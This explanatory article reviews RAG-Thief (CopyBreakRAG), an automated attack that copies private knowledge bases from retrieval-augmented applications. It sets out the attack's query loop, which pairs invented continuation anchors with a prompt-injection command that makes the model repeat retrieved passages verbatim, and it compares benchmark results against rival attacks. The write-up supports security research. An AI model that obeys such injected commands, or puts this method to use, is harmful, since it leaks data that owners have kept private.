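# RAG-Thief: automated extraction of private knowledge bases from retrieval-augmented applications

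## How RAG-Thief extracts a knowledge base

RAG-Thief is an automated attack that copies the private documents behind a question-answering application by asking it questions. It works against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant passages from a document store and gives them to a large language model along with the user's question. Developers use RAG in healthcare, finance, law and scientific research, where the model alone would lack recent or specialist facts. The document store, or knowledge base, is often the expensive part because people have to collect, clean and annotate it. Its owner usually wants customers to benefit from the text without being able to copy it.

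The attack pairs a small language model with a memory of what the application has already leaked. The model uses each leaked passage to write the next questions. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*. The group, from Fudan University in Shanghai and the Chinese internet company Baidu, released the paper in November 2024 and revised it in August 2025, adding a second way of choosing questions and renaming the attack CopyBreakRAG. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) still benchmark it as RAG-Thief in *LeakDojo*, while Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) cite the same paper but call the attack CopyBreak in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*.

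### How a RAG application answers a question

The owner first cuts the documents into short passages called chunks. Adjacent chunks often share some text so that a sentence near the border keeps its context. For instance, OpenAI's file-search tool by default makes chunks of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), each sharing 400 tokens with the next. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

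When a question comes in, the embedding model converts it too, and a retriever picks the *k* chunks whose embeddings lie nearest. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, an early study of privacy in RAG, write the process in two lines, which in slightly simplified form are:

*R*(*q*, *D*) = the *k* chunks *d* in *D* with the smallest distance between *e*(*q*) and *e*(*d*)

*a* = *M*( *R*(*q*, *D*) ‖ *q* )

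Here *q* is the query, *D* the knowledge base, *e* the embedding, *M* the language model and *a* its answer. The sign ‖ joins two texts end to end. Jiang and colleagues set *k* to 3 in their local tests, and OpenAI's tool gives the model up to 20 chunks.

The second line shows why a user with no access to the store can still obtain its text. The model receives the private chunks and the user's question as one prompt. If the user asks the model to repeat all the text around the question, a model that follows instructions well may do so.

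An attacker's query has to steer the retriever toward certain documents and get the model to reproduce them. Zeng and colleagues built their queries from two pieces, one for each task. Jiang and colleagues use the same structure and call the pieces the anchor query and the adversarial command. A single query leaks at most *k* chunks, so copying a whole knowledge base takes many queries, and each has to retrieve chunks the earlier ones did not.

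### What the attacker can see

Jiang and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who can send queries to the application and read its replies but cannot access its code, its embedding model or its language model's parameters. The attacker aims to copy the knowledge base word for word, well enough to launch a rival application with the same functions.

Zhang and colleagues consider two levels of prior knowledge. In an untargeted attack, the attacker does not know what the knowledge base is about. In a targeted attack, the attacker knows the subject, perhaps from the application's public description, and can tell the attacking model to write accordingly, for example as a medical practitioner would. They think the general topic can usually be guessed, which seems right for anything open to the public, since the owner has to tell people what the application is for. They also cap the number of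 rounds and score the attacker by how many distinct chunks it obtains in that time.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out another assumption of attacks like RAG-Thief, that the query goes straight to the retriever. In an application where a model first chooses a search tool and then writes the search text itself, the attacker's wording may not reach the retriever intact. OpenAI's file search also rewrites queries before running them.

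### The extraction loop

Both versions of the attack use the same loop. The program starts with two empty lists. The long-term memory holds every chunk recovered so far, and the short-term memory is a queue of chunks that the program has not yet used to write new queries.

The first query combines an anchor with the adversarial command. Because no text has leaked yet, the anchor is more or less random, or on topic if the attacker knows the topic. The command is meant to make the application's model output the retrieved passages verbatim instead of answering from them. To find one that works, Jiang and colleagues start from known prompt-injection templates (inputs that override a developer's instructions), adjust them based on the replies, and keep one that causes a leak. After that, only the anchor changes. Zhang and colleagues build their benchmark on this separation between a query generator,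 which may learn from replies, and an instruction that stays constant.

Next, the program has to find the chunks in the reply. Language models don't always copy text cleanly, and the leaked text may be mixed with other material. RAG frameworks wrap retrieved passages in standard wording before passing them to the model, and the model tends to reproduce that wording along with the passages. The program looks for this wording, removes it and keeps the text inside.

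The program then checks each recovered chunk against the long-term memory, drops duplicates, and adds new chunks to both memories.

The last step of the cycle, called reflection in the 2024 version and reasoning-based exploitation in the revision, produces the next anchors. The program passes a chunk from the short-term memory to the attacking model. In the main tests this was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model small enough to run on modest hardware. The model examines the chunk's style, structure, context and characters, then writes five plausible passages that could follow it and five that could precede it. Each passage is at least 1,000 tokens long and somewhat different from the others. The program can use any of them as an anchor query. It attaches the command, sends the result, and continues until it reaches the attacker's limit on queries or time.

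*Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a paper on stealing the memories of AI agents, describes the effect as a frontier that expands from an initial seed. By contrast, attacks such as PIDE (Prompt-Injection Data Extraction), which Zhenting Qi and colleagues published in 2024, send queries that don't depend on earlier replies.

In Jiang and colleagues' local tests, each store held 100 chunks, each query retrieved three, and the attacker had 200 queries. An attacker who never retrieved the same chunk twice would need only 34. Writing ten continuations for every chunk and sending each as its own query would take 1,000, so 200 queries cover the full set of continuations for only 20 chunks. The program therefore has to retrieve most of the store incidentally, while sending continuations of a minority of the chunks, and every duplicate takes a place that a new chunk could have filled.

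### Why the next query lands near an unseen chunk

If neighboring chunks overlap by *n* characters, the last *n* characters of one are the first *n* of the next, so an attacker who has the first chunk already has the opening of the second. The revised paper makes this a separate strategy, in which the program uses text from both ends of a chunk as an anchor. Jiang and colleagues' local stores had chunks of up to 1,500 words with up to 300 words of overlap. Under OpenAI's default, a larger share of each chunk overlaps, and the second half of a full-sized chunk is the first half of the next.

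Owners may not get much in return for the overlap between chunks. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, varied the overlap in a standard industrial setup and found that it raised indexing costs with no measurable benefit. The study used one retriever and one question set, so the result may not hold for every application.

Overlap also hinders the attacker. Qi and colleagues observe that queries built from the text before and after a known passage overlap with one another, and so keep retrieving the same material. They also compared stores of whole records with stores of fixed-length chunks that overlapped by 20%. Every attack they tried extracted less private information per retrieved token from the chunks. They attribute this to the repeated text and to fixed-length cuts breaking up the narrative. I therefore read overlap as only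 a partial help to the attacker, since it points to the next chunk but makes part of the reply redundant.

Some stores have no overlap. Zhang and colleagues, for example, stored each document as a single unit. There the attacker depends on the invented continuations, which work even though a small model guessing at the next page of a private document will get most of the details wrong.

The retriever, however, compares embeddings and cannot check facts. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used this property in ordinary search two years before RAG-Thief. Its method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary document that answers the user's question, then searches for real documents with similar embeddings. The imaginary document can contain false details, but the paper describes the embedding as a "lossy compressor" that drops some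 of them and mostly keeps the general pattern of a relevant document. On one standard set of web-search questions, HyDE raised the ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100 with the same retriever. RAG-Thief's continuations exploit the same property, but start from a leaked chunk instead of a user's question.

Qi and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On a store of medical dialogues, the similarity between CopyBreak's queries and the chunks they retrieved centered on about 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. For Cohen and colleagues' Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), which uses an embedding model to build queries token by token, it was about 0.2.

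RAG-Thief's guesses about what follows a chunk work best when the text is continuous, as in a novel. In a file of medical cases, the next chunk may concern a different patient with a different illness, which can't be predicted from the first case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A guessed continuation can still retrieve cases on a similar topic, wherever they appear in the file.

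### Three rounds on a nine-chunk store

Suppose a boatyard's knowledge base has nine chunks. Chunks 1 to 6 are consecutive parts of an engine manual, and chunks 7 to 9 are a mooring price list. The retriever returns two chunks per query, and the model repeats both.

| Round | Anchor query | Chunks in the reply | New chunks | Long-term memory afterwards | Short-term memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
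| 1 | Random text that happens to mention oil | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | Backward continuation of chunk 3 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2 |
| 3 | Forward continuation of chunk 3 | 3, 4 | none | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2 |

At the start of round 2, the program takes chunk 3 off the queue, and the attacking model guesses what came before it. The guess is similar to both chunks 2 and 3, so the application returns both. The program discards chunk 3, which it already has, and adds chunk 2 to both memories. In round 3, the model guesses what follows chunk 3 accurately enough to retrieve chunk 4. The application leaks two complete chunks, but the attacker gains nothing because the program already has both. The program receives the text without chunk numbers, so it had no way to check beforehand whether it already had what follows chunk 3.

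Later rounds would take chunk 4 from the queue and probably reach chunk 5, then chunk 6, while chunk 2 leads back to chunk 1. The attack would not reach the price list, because a table of mooring fees is not a plausible continuation of a passage about engines. The anchors would keep retrieving chunks 1 to 6 until the queue is empty.

### What the August 2025 revision added

CopyBreakRAG deals with this kind of stall by adding "curiosity-driven exploration". The attacking model writes a random text, and the program compares its embedding with that of every chunk in the long-term memory. The program accepts the text as an anchor only if the highest similarity is below 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Otherwise, it adds the text to the model's chat history, and the model tries again with something different in meaning.

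In the boatyard example, a random text about bilge pumps might score 0.72 against chunk 4, and the program would reject it. A text about unpaid invoices might score no higher than 0.31 against anything recovered so far. The program would send it and likely retrieve chunks 8 and 9, the nearest ones. It would add both chunks to the two memories and could then find chunk 7 through ordinary continuations.

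RAG-Thief can explore either at random, with a preset probability, or after a fixed number of ordinary rounds. The experiments used the second method, with one random query every ten rounds. Because the program doesn't detect stalls, it explores on schedule even while the continuations are productive. When they stop producing new text, it may spend several more rounds on duplicates before the next random query.

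The 0.6 rule keeps a query away from known chunks but doesn't bring it closer to unknown ones, so a text on medieval poetry would pass as easily as one on invoices. A plain nearest-*k* retriever returns chunks even for the poetry, unless the owner has set a minimum similarity. An unrelated query can therefore still retrieve new chunks.

The attacker needs an embedding model to apply the rule, but it can differ from the application's. Qi and colleagues found that CopyBreak performed about equally well whether or not the two models matched, which supports their description of the attack as black-box.

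### In what sense the attacker is an agent

Jiang and colleagues call CopyBreakRAG an agent, meaning a system built on a language model that observes its surroundings, keeps a memory and takes actions. The description fits in a narrow sense, because the program reads replies, stores what it finds, and uses what it has stored to shape its next query.

Ordinary code controls most of the attack. The attacker sets the goal and stopping point in advance, a queue determines which chunk comes next, and a counter determines when to explore. The language model writes the anchors. Tuning the adversarial command takes some trial and error, but once a command works, the program keeps using it. In the published algorithm, the model does not plan how to extract the whole store or judge which unexplored region looks most promising.

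## The authors' tests on local and commercial applications

The main evidence for how well RAG-Thief works comes from applications that Jiang and colleagues built to test it. For the local tests, they used LangChain, a popular open-source framework for language-model applications. They filled three knowledge bases with public text as a stand-in for private data: doctor–patient exchanges from the HealthCareMagic dataset, emails by employees of the energy company Enron, and the first five chapters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

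They built nine applications by pairing each store with each of three models: GPT-4, Qwen2-72B-Instruct (an open model from Alibaba) and GLM-4-Plus (from the Chinese company Zhipu). They ran an untargeted and a targeted attack on each application, each with 200 queries written by the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

### How they scored the attack

The chunk recovery rate is the share of all the chunks in the knowledge base that the attacker recovers. Each store had 100 chunks, so each percentage point is one chunk. The definition sets no cutoff for how exact a copy has to be, but two further measures compare each recovered chunk *S* with its original *T*:

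semantic similarity = *e*(*S*) · *e*(*T*) / ( ‖*e*(*S*)‖ ‖*e*(*T*)‖ )

edit distance = *L*(*S*, *T*) / max( |*S*|, |*T*| )

As before, *e* is an embedding. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. *L* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing *L* by the length of the longer text gives 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for texts with nothing in common.

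In the revised paper, similarity was 1 in every local test, and edit distance ranged from 0.013 to 0.049, or 13 to 49 small changes in a chunk of 1,000 characters. Jiang and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to punctuation. In the medical example they print, GPT-4 also changed "mucous" to "mucus" and fixed a clumsy sentence in the doctor's reply, but kept the doctor's name and specialty.

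These two measures cover only the chunks that the attack recovered. A run that copied five chunks perfectly would score as well on them as a run that copied ninety perfectly, so the recovery rate is the most important measure.

### Extraction rates

The table shows the range across the three application models. The first row is the 2024 attack, and the other rows come from the 2025 revision. The 2024 paper also reported an untargeted range of 8–19% for PIDE.

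| Attack | Medical | Email | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief (2024), untargeted | 51–54% | 52–58% | 69–73% |
| CopyBreakRAG (2025), untargeted | 60–61% | 61–63% | 76–78% |
| CopyBreakRAG (2025), targeted | 62–64% | 65–67% | 80–81% |
| PIDE, untargeted | 17–19% | 16–18% | 8–9% |
| PIDE, targeted | 19–23% | 16–17% | 30–35% |
| DGEA, untargeted | 41–42% | 36–41% | 40–46% |
| DGEA, targeted | 46–49% | 45–48% | 50–53% |

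RAG-Thief's results were almost the same whichever model ran behind the store. The largest gap between models in the revised results is two chunks, which is too small to rank them.

Jiang and colleagues summarize their results as a recovery rate of over 70% in both local and commercial tests, but in the local tests only the Harry Potter results support that figure. Recovery from the medical and email stores never exceeded 67%, even when the attacker knew the subject, and in the 2024 version the untargeted attack recovered little more than half of each.

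They also report that the revised attack beats PIDE by 45% on average. That figure is in percentage points, since a relative gain of 45% would put PIDE's average in the untargeted tests at about 46%, and it was 14%. The table shows a lead of 52 points in the untargeted tests and 47 in the targeted ones, so the reported figure is, if anything, low. In the untargeted tests, RAG-Thief recovered more than four times as many chunks as PIDE.

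Unlike RAG-Thief, DGEA needs the application's own embedding model, yet it still trailed RAG-Thief by about 26 percentage points in untargeted attacks and 21 in targeted ones. Both of the other methods nearly stopped finding new chunks after about 100 queries, while RAG-Thief kept finding them, though more slowly. Jiang and colleagues expect that, with enough queries, random exploration would help RAG-Thief recover close to 100% of the chunks, but they did not run it long enough to test this.

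In untargeted attacks, the midpoints of the revision's ranges were six to eight points higher than those of the 2024 attack. Exploration is the obvious reason, but the published tests don't isolate its effect because they include no run without it. The authors varied the number of exploratory queries from 20, the normal setting, to all 200. In targeted attacks, more exploration extracted fewer chunks, presumably because each random query took a turn that could have been used for a continuation. The attack still beat PIDE when all 200 queries were random.

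### The size of the stores

The revised paper gives the sizes of the three stores as 109,128 words or 25,000 tokens (medical), 149,417 words or 47,000 tokens (email), and 124,141 words or 31,000 tokens (Harry Potter). The word and token counts can't both be right, because English text normally has more tokens than words. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PIDE, puts the whole Harry Potter book at 77,000 words, so the five chapters in the store cannot contain 124,141.

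The "words" are almost certainly characters, since that would give a normal ratio of three to four and a half characters per token. The chunk limit of 1,500 "words" is probably in characters too; the medical chunk printed in the paper has about 140 words. Each store was therefore much smaller than it sounds, perhaps 20,000 to 35,000 words.

The query budget was generous for stores of this size. At three chunks per query, 200 queries make 600 retrievals from 100 chunks. If every query had drawn three chunks at random, the attacker could have expected to see all but 0.2 of them:

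100 × (1 − 0.97²⁰⁰) ≈ 99.8

The untargeted attack on the medical store found about 61 chunks. The retriever must have kept returning the same ones, while some 39 others were never retrieved or never appeared in the reply. RAG-Thief does better than PIDE because it avoids this repetition more often, though not entirely.

For the same reason, the percentages don't carry over to a large store. With 10,000 chunks and the same settings, even a perfect attacker would need at least 3,334 queries to extract them all, and 200 queries could retrieve at most 6% of the store. The results therefore apply more directly to a company with a few dozen pages of documents than to one with a large archive.

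### Why the novel leaked more

In the revised untargeted tests, RAG-Thief extracted about 15 more chunks from the Harry Potter store than from the other stores. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the novel's continuity, which makes the next chunk easier to guess. The paper's text puts the medical and email rates about 28% lower, which doesn't match the table whether 28% means percentage points or a relative difference.

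The results for PIDE support this. Untargeted PIDE, which writes no continuations, did worst on Harry Potter, recovering 8–9 chunks compared with 16–19 from the other stores. If the novel were just easier to leak, PIDE should have done better on it too. Once the attacker knew the subject, PIDE's rate on the novel rose to 30–35%, which makes sense because a model can easily write questions about a famous book. Knowing that a store held emails did not improve PIDE's rate.

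Continuity may also help the model copy text after retrieval. Zhenting Qi and colleagues found that a model reproduced more of its retrieved text when chunks ended at full sentences than when they were cut off at a fixed length. A few long chunks also leaked more than many short ones with the same total amount of text. They suggest that coherent text is easier for models to repeat.

### Did the models already know the book?

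Jiang and colleagues give convincing evidence that the recovered Harry Potter text came from the store, although GPT-4 and the other application models may well have been trained on the book and could have recited it from memory. The recovered passages begin and end exactly where the store's chunks do, often in the middle of a sentence, and a model reciting from memory would be unlikely to stop at those arbitrary cuts. The models' responses also contain the standard wording that RAG frameworks put around retrieved text.

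Familiarity with the text could still have made the copying more exact. Zhenting Qi and colleagues had Llama 2 chat models repeat retrieved passages from Harry Potter and from Wikipedia articles created after November 1, 2023, too recent to be in the models' training data. On a measure of word overlap that runs to 100, the smallest model scored 93 on Harry Potter and 80 on the articles, and the largest scored 95 and 90. The models therefore copied heavily even from unfamiliar text. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of scores, because the two tests used different kinds of questions.

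The reply about boundaries doesn't cover the attacking model. Qwen2-1.5B may also have memorized parts of the book, which would make its guesses about the next page closer to the real chunks than guesses about an unpublished manuscript would be. All three datasets are public and older than the models, so the attacking model could have been trained on all the continuous text in the tests. The 76–81% for Harry Potter may be too high an estimate for a private document of the same kind.

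### Chunks per query and the size of the attacker

Jiang and colleagues varied *k* from 1 to 9 on the medical store, using GLM-4-Plus to generate the answers. Recovery rose with *k* in both targeted and untargeted attacks. They add that *k* = 1, the safest setting, is rare in practice because it makes the application much less useful.

Zhenting Qi and colleagues had found the same trend with a different model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, and a store of recent Wikipedia articles. The model reproduced more characters of the retrieved text when there were more chunks and when the chunks were longer.

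The attacking model's size mattered much less. Jiang and colleagues tried four Qwen2 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on the email store, and the largest recovered only slightly more than the smallest. This fits how the attack works, since a continuation only has to resemble the next chunk in general meaning. An attacker can therefore use a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. However, skill at continuing a passage should help least with emails. A larger model might have more of an advantage on a novel or a manual, but they did not test this.

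### OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze

Jiang and colleagues ran the commercial tests on OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze, two platforms where customers can build their own assistants and upload documents for them. For ethical reasons, they attacked only applications they had built themselves. They built two on each platform, one with the medical text and one with the Harry Potter chapters, and ran the untargeted attack on each application with 200 queries.

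| Platform | Medical | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPTs | 77% | 71% |
| ByteDance's Coze | 83% | 89% |

The copies were again nearly exact, with edit distances of 0.022 or less. These results show that the attack worked on commercial software whose internal prompts and retrieval settings the authors did not control, though the exact percentages are less reliable than that general finding.

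All four rates in the 2025 paper are identical to those in the 2024 version, although the algorithm had changed and every local rate had gone up. The authors most likely reused the old results, so the figures reported for CopyBreakRAG probably describe the original RAG-Thief.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. In the local tests, the authors had split the documents themselves and knew all 100 chunks, but OpenAI's platform splits uploaded files automatically. The paper describes the recorded quantity as the proportion of text successfully extracted and doesn't explain how this became a chunk recovery rate. The authors may have compared the replies with the chunks from their local stores.

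The GPTs may not have retrieved these documents in chunks. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the data that 1,466 GPTs exchanged with users' browsers and found that the GPTs' search tool returned whole files, smallest first, up to a total of about 100,000 tokens. The two test files, at 25,000 and 31,000 tokens, would both have fitted under that limit. OpenAI's help text, which a user appears to quote in the forum thread *File Search pricing (retreive the docs info)*, also indicates that a GPT can receive short documents whole.

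If that happened, the test on GPTs measured something different from the local tests. The attacker would not have needed to steer the retriever toward unseen chunks, and any missing text would be due to refusals or limits on reply length. This would help explain why the medical store leaked far more on GPTs (77%) than in the 2024 local tests (51–54%), and why it leaked more than Harry Potter on GPTs but less in the local tests.

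Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPTs leaked less than Coze because of OpenAI's alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests. They didn't test this explanation, and the platforms' retrieval methods could account for the difference just as well. The revised abstract describes the platforms as having "essential protection" in place, but the paper doesn't identify which protections were active. It cites OpenAI's general page on security and privacy, an outside website's guide to prompt-injection defenses, and a page of Coze documentation about tracing.

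### Attacks on existing GPTs, and what has changed since

In March 2024, eight months before RAG-Thief appeared, Zhenting Qi and colleagues did attack other people's applications. They picked 25 GPTs from OpenAI's public store, in fields such as law, finance, medicine and cybersecurity, and asked each to suggest questions about its own subject. They used those questions as anchors for their attack queries. All 25 GPTs leaked text from their files, 17 on the first query and the other eight on the second, and each query yielded about 750 words on average. These results are better evidence than the RAG-Thief tests that applications in ordinary use were exposed, though Qi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of a GPT's stored text leaked.

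To measure coverage, they sent 100 queries to each of two further GPTs. They recovered 41.73% of the first Harry Potter book, about 32,000 words, from a GPT built on the series, and 3.22% of the text from one they had filled with 1.57 million words of recent Wikipedia articles. That 3.22% is about 50,000 words, more than any store in Jiang and colleagues' local tests contained. It may be the source of the CopyBreakRAG abstract's claim that earlier query-based attacks usually extract less than 4%, although PIDE extracted more than that in every one of the authors' own tests.

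Later evidence about OpenAI's protections is mixed. Shen and colleagues reported in June 2025 that OpenAI allowed only a GPT's builder to download its files, but that they could get around this in most of the GPTs that had a certain built-in tool switched on. They also tested three instructions that builders had written to stop such leaks, and each failed in at least one GPT. OpenAI acknowledged their report, but the paper records no fix. No one seems to have published a comparable outside test of Coze.

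OpenAI has since stopped letting personal accounts create or publish GPTs, though existing ones remain usable, according to its undated help page *Troubleshooting GPTs*. Repeating the RAG-Thief test on a newly built GPT would now require a managed workspace, such as a company's, that allows members to create them.

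## Independent tests with newer models

In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, RAG-Thief recovered almost the same number of chunks from every application model. Other groups have since tested it on newer models and larger stores, and found large differences between models. The broadest comparison uses LeakDojo, a test framework that Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026. They ran six attacks on applications built with six main models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini-3-flash, and tested eight more models on one of the stores.

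The four stores held scientific, medical and financial documents and the Enron emails. They ranged in size from 3,633 to 577,401 documents. Each attack had 200 queries. Most scores are averages over three designs: a plain RAG application, one with a reranker (which reorders the retrieved documents by relevance), and one with both a reranker and a rewriter (which turns the user's question into several search queries).

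Zhang and colleagues use three main measures, where *N* is the number of queries:

cumulative leakage = distinct chunks leaked / (*k* × *N*)

retrieval coverage = distinct chunks retrieved / (*k* × *N*)

trigger rate = queries that leaked at least one chunk / *N*

A chunk counts as leaked if more than half of its words appear in the reply in the same order. If every query retrieved only new chunks, an attacker could obtain at most *k* × *N* chunks, where *k* is the number retrieved per query and *N* is the number of queries. LeakDojo's retriever passes five chunks to the model per query, so the maximum for 200 queries is 5 × 200 = 1,000.

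### GPT-5.1 usually ignored the command

The table gives the range across the four stores. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) introduced Pirate, the rival attack in the last column.

| Application model | RAG-Thief: trigger rate | RAG-Thief: coverage | RAG-Thief: leakage | Pirate: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0–21.0% | 29.2–57.6% | 3.3–9.9% | 43.8–83.2% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 34.5–61.0% | 30.3–69.4% | 17.7–44.4% | 50.1–88.3% |
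| o4-mini | 41.5–53.0% | 24.1–49.3% | 16.3–28.4% | 52.1–73.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 97.5–100% | 44.1–68.6% | 42.9–64.1% | 53.9–70.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 98.5–100% | 39.2–66.0% | 39.0–65.3% | 22.1–54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.3–100% | 38.7–74.8% | 38.5–64.4% | 6.8–57.3% |

On GPT-5.1, the adversarial command failed far more often than the retrieval did. With the Enron store, RAG-Thief's queries retrieved 576 different emails, but only 8 of the 200 queries made the model repeat any of them. When GPT-5.1 did comply, it copied at least 92% of the best-matching document on average, in long unbroken runs. (LeakDojo calls this last measure the chunk recovery rate, the name that Jiang and colleagues use for the share of the store recovered.)

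Retrieval held up even though RAG-Thief writes its queries from leaked text and had very little of it. The 8 successful queries leaked about 33 emails, which is enough material for 330 queries at ten continuations each.

Other attacks did extract data from GPT-5.1. On every store, at least 84% of Pirate's queries triggered a leak. Even the early attack by Zeng and colleagues, which does not adapt its queries to the application's replies, reached a cumulative leakage of 35.9–69.5%. On DeepSeek-V3, RAG-Thief did better than Pirate. With the Enron store, RAG-Thief's leakage was 64.4%, the highest of the six attacks, while Pirate's was 6.8% and its command worked on only 12% of queries.

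Zhang and colleagues tested each attack with one fixed command. In Jiang and colleagues' procedure, the attacker adjusts the command until one works, so someone using RAG-Thief against GPT-5.1 would probably have tried another. The 3.3–9.9% therefore reflects how GPT-5.1 handled one wording, and the full method could do better.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, with a correlation of 0.578 between trigger rate and the score on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. RAG-Thief's results don't fit that pattern. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-8B have nearly the same IFEval score (86.3 and 86.5), but their trigger rates on the medical store were 9.5% and 99.5%. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest IFEval score of the six main models but had a trigger rate near 100%.

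### Leakage as a product of two rates

Zhang and colleagues found that the anchor query and the adversarial command contribute almost independently to leakage, so that

cumulative leakage ≈ trigger rate × retrieval coverage

With Gemini-3-flash and the Enron store, RAG-Thief had a trigger rate of 61.0% and coverage of 69.4%. The rule predicts leakage of 0.610 × 0.694 = 42.3%, and the measured leakage was 44.4%.

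The rule is less accurate when the command rarely works. On GPT-5.1 with the scientific store, it predicts 0.130 × 0.337 = 4.4%, but the measured figure was 9.9%. This is probably because coverage is measured over all 200 queries, many of which retrieved the same documents, while the 26 successful queries had fewer chances to repeat one another. Those 26 queries leaked about 99 documents, or nearly four new ones each, while the full run retrieved fewer than two new documents per query.

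Zhang and colleagues tested the rule further on Qwen-3-8B with the scientific store, pairing each attack's queries with each attack's command to make 36 combinations. Most of the predictions were close, but in two-thirds of the combinations the command worked at least 86% of the time, so leakage had to be close to coverage anyway.

The same experiment suggests that RAG-Thief's queries are its weakness on a model that obeys it. RAG-Thief as published leaked 46.8%, and Pirate leaked 56.3%. Replacing RAG-Thief's queries with Pirate's, while keeping RAG-Thief's command, raised leakage to 63.2%. That was also higher than Pirate's own result, so RAG-Thief had the better command on this model.

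A rewriter also made RAG-Thief's queries less effective. On the eight additional models, all tested with the medical store, the attack leaked 30.8–46.1% from plain applications and 26.4–31.1% from applications with a reranker and a rewriter. A reranker alone did not lower the figure. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting raises coverage on average across attacks because it improves badly written queries. But RAG-Thief's queries imitate the documents they are meant to retrieve, and rewriting them as ordinary questions probably removes some of that resemblance.

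### Following topics instead of pages

Pirate, like RAG-Thief, uses leaked text to write new queries, but it works from topic words instead of guessing what comes next in the text. It extracts these words from each new chunk and gives each one a score. To write a query, it picks a few words, favoring those with high scores, and has a small language model write a text about them. When a query returns chunks that the attacker already has, Pirate lowers the scores of the topic words in those chunks. The attack stops when every score reaches zero.

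This lets Pirate detect when a subject has stopped producing new text, which RAG-Thief cannot do. Di Maio and colleagues compared the two attacks in December 2024, before Jiang and colleagues added exploration to RAG-Thief, so they tested the original version. They built three chatbots, each with a store of 1,000 chunks chosen to cover different parts of the source material. This would have removed many of the neighboring passages that RAG-Thief relies on.

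In 300 attack rounds, RAG-Thief extracted 41.9% of the medical store, 10.6% of an encyclopedia store and 11.3% of a biomedical research store. Pirate extracted 56.2%, 20.1% and 27.4% of the same stores, respectively.

Di Maio and colleagues then let both attacks run until they stopped on their own. RAG-Thief ran out of text to continue from after 1,420, 353 and 242 rounds, having leaked 71.0%, 30.9% and 13.6% of the three stores. Pirate ran for 4,305 to 9,805 rounds and leaked 95.8%, 78.8% and 88.8%. Much of that lead came from the extra rounds. When they stopped Pirate at the same point as RAG-Thief, it was still ahead on the medical and biomedical stores but behind on the encyclopedia, 22.3% to 30.9%.

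These runs show the stall that the August 2025 revision is meant to fix. They also cast doubt on Jiang and colleagues' expectation of nearly 100% recovery with enough queries, at least for the version without exploration.

### A benchmark of retrieval alone

Qi and colleagues tested the revised attack, called CopyBreak, in a benchmark for the KDD 2026 data-mining conference. They used medical dialogues, the Enron emails, and question sets about Harry Potter and Pokémon, and compared six ways of choosing what to retrieve. Their retrieval score is the number of distinct chunks retrieved divided by the total retrieved, including repeats. It doesn't depend on whether the model then reveals the text.

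Without defenses, CopyBreak averaged 26.5% across the four datasets, so almost three of every four chunks it retrieved were repeats. DGEA averaged 60.9%. A simpler method, which picks the embedding of a random Wikipedia sentence and builds a query token by token to approach it, scored 56.9%. This method does not adapt to the replies, but its targets are spread out roughly as natural text is.

Qi and colleagues attribute CopyBreak's low score to its overlapping continuations, but their attempt to fix this only weakly supports the explanation. Requiring each new query to differ from all earlier ones raised the random-embedding method's score from 56.9% to 71.8%, but CopyBreak's only from 26.5% to 27.7%. They attribute the small gain to the fact that CopyBreak can only reject a text and ask the language model for another, whereas the embedding methods can move a query directly away from the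 old ones. CopyBreak's queries may also have already differed enough to pass the rule and still retrieved the same nearest chunks.

The main comparison used records stored whole. Splitting them into fixed-length chunks reduced the amount of private information extracted per retrieved token, but storing the same information as short statements linking two entities increased it, because each token then carried more private information. An owner who moves from documents to a knowledge graph may therefore expose more private information with each query.

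### Why the benchmarks disagree about DGEA

DGEA had the best retrieval score in Qi and colleagues' KDD benchmark but one of the worst in LeakDojo, where it covered 5.1–17.1% of the possible maximum, compared with 24.1–74.8% for RAG-Thief. The choice of metric can't explain why DGEA's results differ between the two benchmarks, because LeakDojo calculates coverage in nearly the same way as the KDD benchmark calculates its retrieval score.

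Access to the embedding model probably explains much more. DGEA aims each query at a point far from what it has already extracted. The resulting string of tokens is not normal language, and another embedding model may place it somewhere else. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA did well only when the attacker and the application used the same model. LeakDojo assumes the attacker doesn't know the application's configuration, which would rule out that advantage.

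Di Maio and colleagues ran DGEA with and without the application's embedding model. Its queries reached 38.0%, 16.8% and 28.5% of the three stores with that model and 27.5%, 4.9% and 15.9% without it, although the runs without it also used different application models.

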